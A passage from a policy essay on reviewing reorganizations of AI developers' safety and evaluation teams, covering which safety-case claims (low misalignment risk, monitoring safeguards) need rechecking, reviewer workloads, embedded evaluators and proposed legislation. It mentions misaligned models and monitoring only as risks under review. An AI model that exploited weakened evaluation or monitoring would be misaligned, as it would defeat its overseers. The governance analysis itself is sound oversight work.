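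| 3.1 to 3.3. Earlier models and the training process suggest that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely | Probably nothing at first |
| 3.4. The alignment assessment suggests the same | The assessment has fewer or shallower tests |
| 4. Unknown misalignment in particular contexts is likely to do little harm | A smaller team tries fewer situations |
| 5 and 6. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | One person can test the monitoring system |
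| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | People who might notice a new threat may leave |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Only access rights need checking |

Most of the argument needs rechecking, although the model has not changed. The revised plan would shorten the review, but the company would still have to confirm claims 1, 3.4, 5 and 6 before the launch.

### Paperwork, delay and weak structures

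A developer could complete all these steps on paper while its safety committee approves whatever the head of product wants. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to AI among the industries it examines, cites research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident. They found that it encouraged "automated decision making", so serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a company cannot install a safety culture like software and expect a predictable reduction in risk.

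Both papers are right that a procedure cannot make directors willing to refuse. But some requirements are harder to satisfy on paper than others. A promise to "provide training" is easy to sign off, whereas having two evaluators re-mark 150 results shows whether they can do it correctly. Reserving the full procedure for the top grade also gives reviewers more time for each case. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, organizations with strong safety records spread responsibility for safety widely but are clear about who makes decisions. Naming the safety committee in advance makes it clear who decides.

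Speed is the objection AI managers are most likely to raise, but the review delays the transfer of staff, not necessarily the model. If the invented company had moved all ten evaluators and still insisted on a full evaluation, even with the new tools it would have needed

105 ÷ (10 × 0.85) ≈ 12.4 weeks

and missed its launch date by more than two weeks. The review protected the schedule as well as the tests.

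The objection is stronger when a change would improve safety. After a break-in, a developer may need to move twenty engineers to security the same day. It should be able to move them first and complete the review within a week, as long as someone immediately records what work those engineers have stopped doing.

Change control can also preserve a bad structure. AI companies are young, and some may never have had enough evaluators. If a manager must justify strengthening a weak team but nobody has to justify leaving it weak, the procedure favours the existing arrangement. Britain's Condition 36 partly avoids this by requiring adequate staff whether or not the company is changing anything. When an AI developer first writes its baseline, it could likewise check whether the present team can finish its work. It should then compare each proposal with the team it has, not with an ideal one. These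 steps will not fully solve the problem if the reviewers benefit from the present structure.

### Who could halt a reorganization

Britain's power to halt a reorganization works because operators need a licence and the regulator employs specialists who can question their plans. AI developers in the United States need no licence, and a regulator would struggle to find such specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises concerns about the shortage of qualified auditing organizations, but cites product testing laboratories as evidence that enough demand can eventually create them.

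A legal requirement would not by itself solve this. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) comments on a proposed US framework that would require a government body, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. A deadline like this is acceptable for minor reorganizations, but changes in the top grade should need the reviewer's explicit approval.

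The number of reviewers needed is probably small. The institute counts roughly five leading developers. If each makes four top-grade changes a year, and each change takes two reviewers three weeks, the work comes to

5 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 120 person-weeks a year

or fewer than three full-time people. Even if the true figure is three times as high, a small office could do it. These reviewers would not have to decide whether a model is safe, which nobody can yet do reliably. They would have to understand evaluation well enough to notice a missing enabler, and people with that knowledge are in demand at the companies they would be checking.

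A board committee could hold the power today. It would be quick and well informed, but its members face the same commercial pressure as the managers, and the company could abolish it.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, are more independent. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team, with no Anthropic veto over what they publish about risk. They would be well placed to notice that half an evaluation team had gone and could tell the public, but they could not stop it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. That is a strong argument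 against relying on METR to halt anything, but a weaker one against using it to give warning.

Only a government could hold a power that the company cannot take away. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced development. The legislation would let the government block risky training. California and New York already require some safety disclosures, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for adding regular risk reports and published independent reviews.

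Two of the five principles could cover reorganizations with little extra law, though none is specifically about them. A mandatory risk assessment could state which safety teams have changed since the last one and which claims the company reviewed as a result. The speed limit would create a pause before a much stronger model helps build the next, and a developer could use that pause to confirm that its baseline is still accurate. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Fourteen days is long enough to count the evaluators and finish a short handover, but too short to train a replacement.

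A government that could block models would also have indirect control over staffing, because it could refuse permission until a company had enough people to finish the tests. But it could use that control only after the evaluators had moved. A developer could reduce that delay now by telling its embedded evaluators about every top-grade change ten working days in advance, much as British nuclear companies notify ONR, and by letting its board committee halt the change if those evaluators object.
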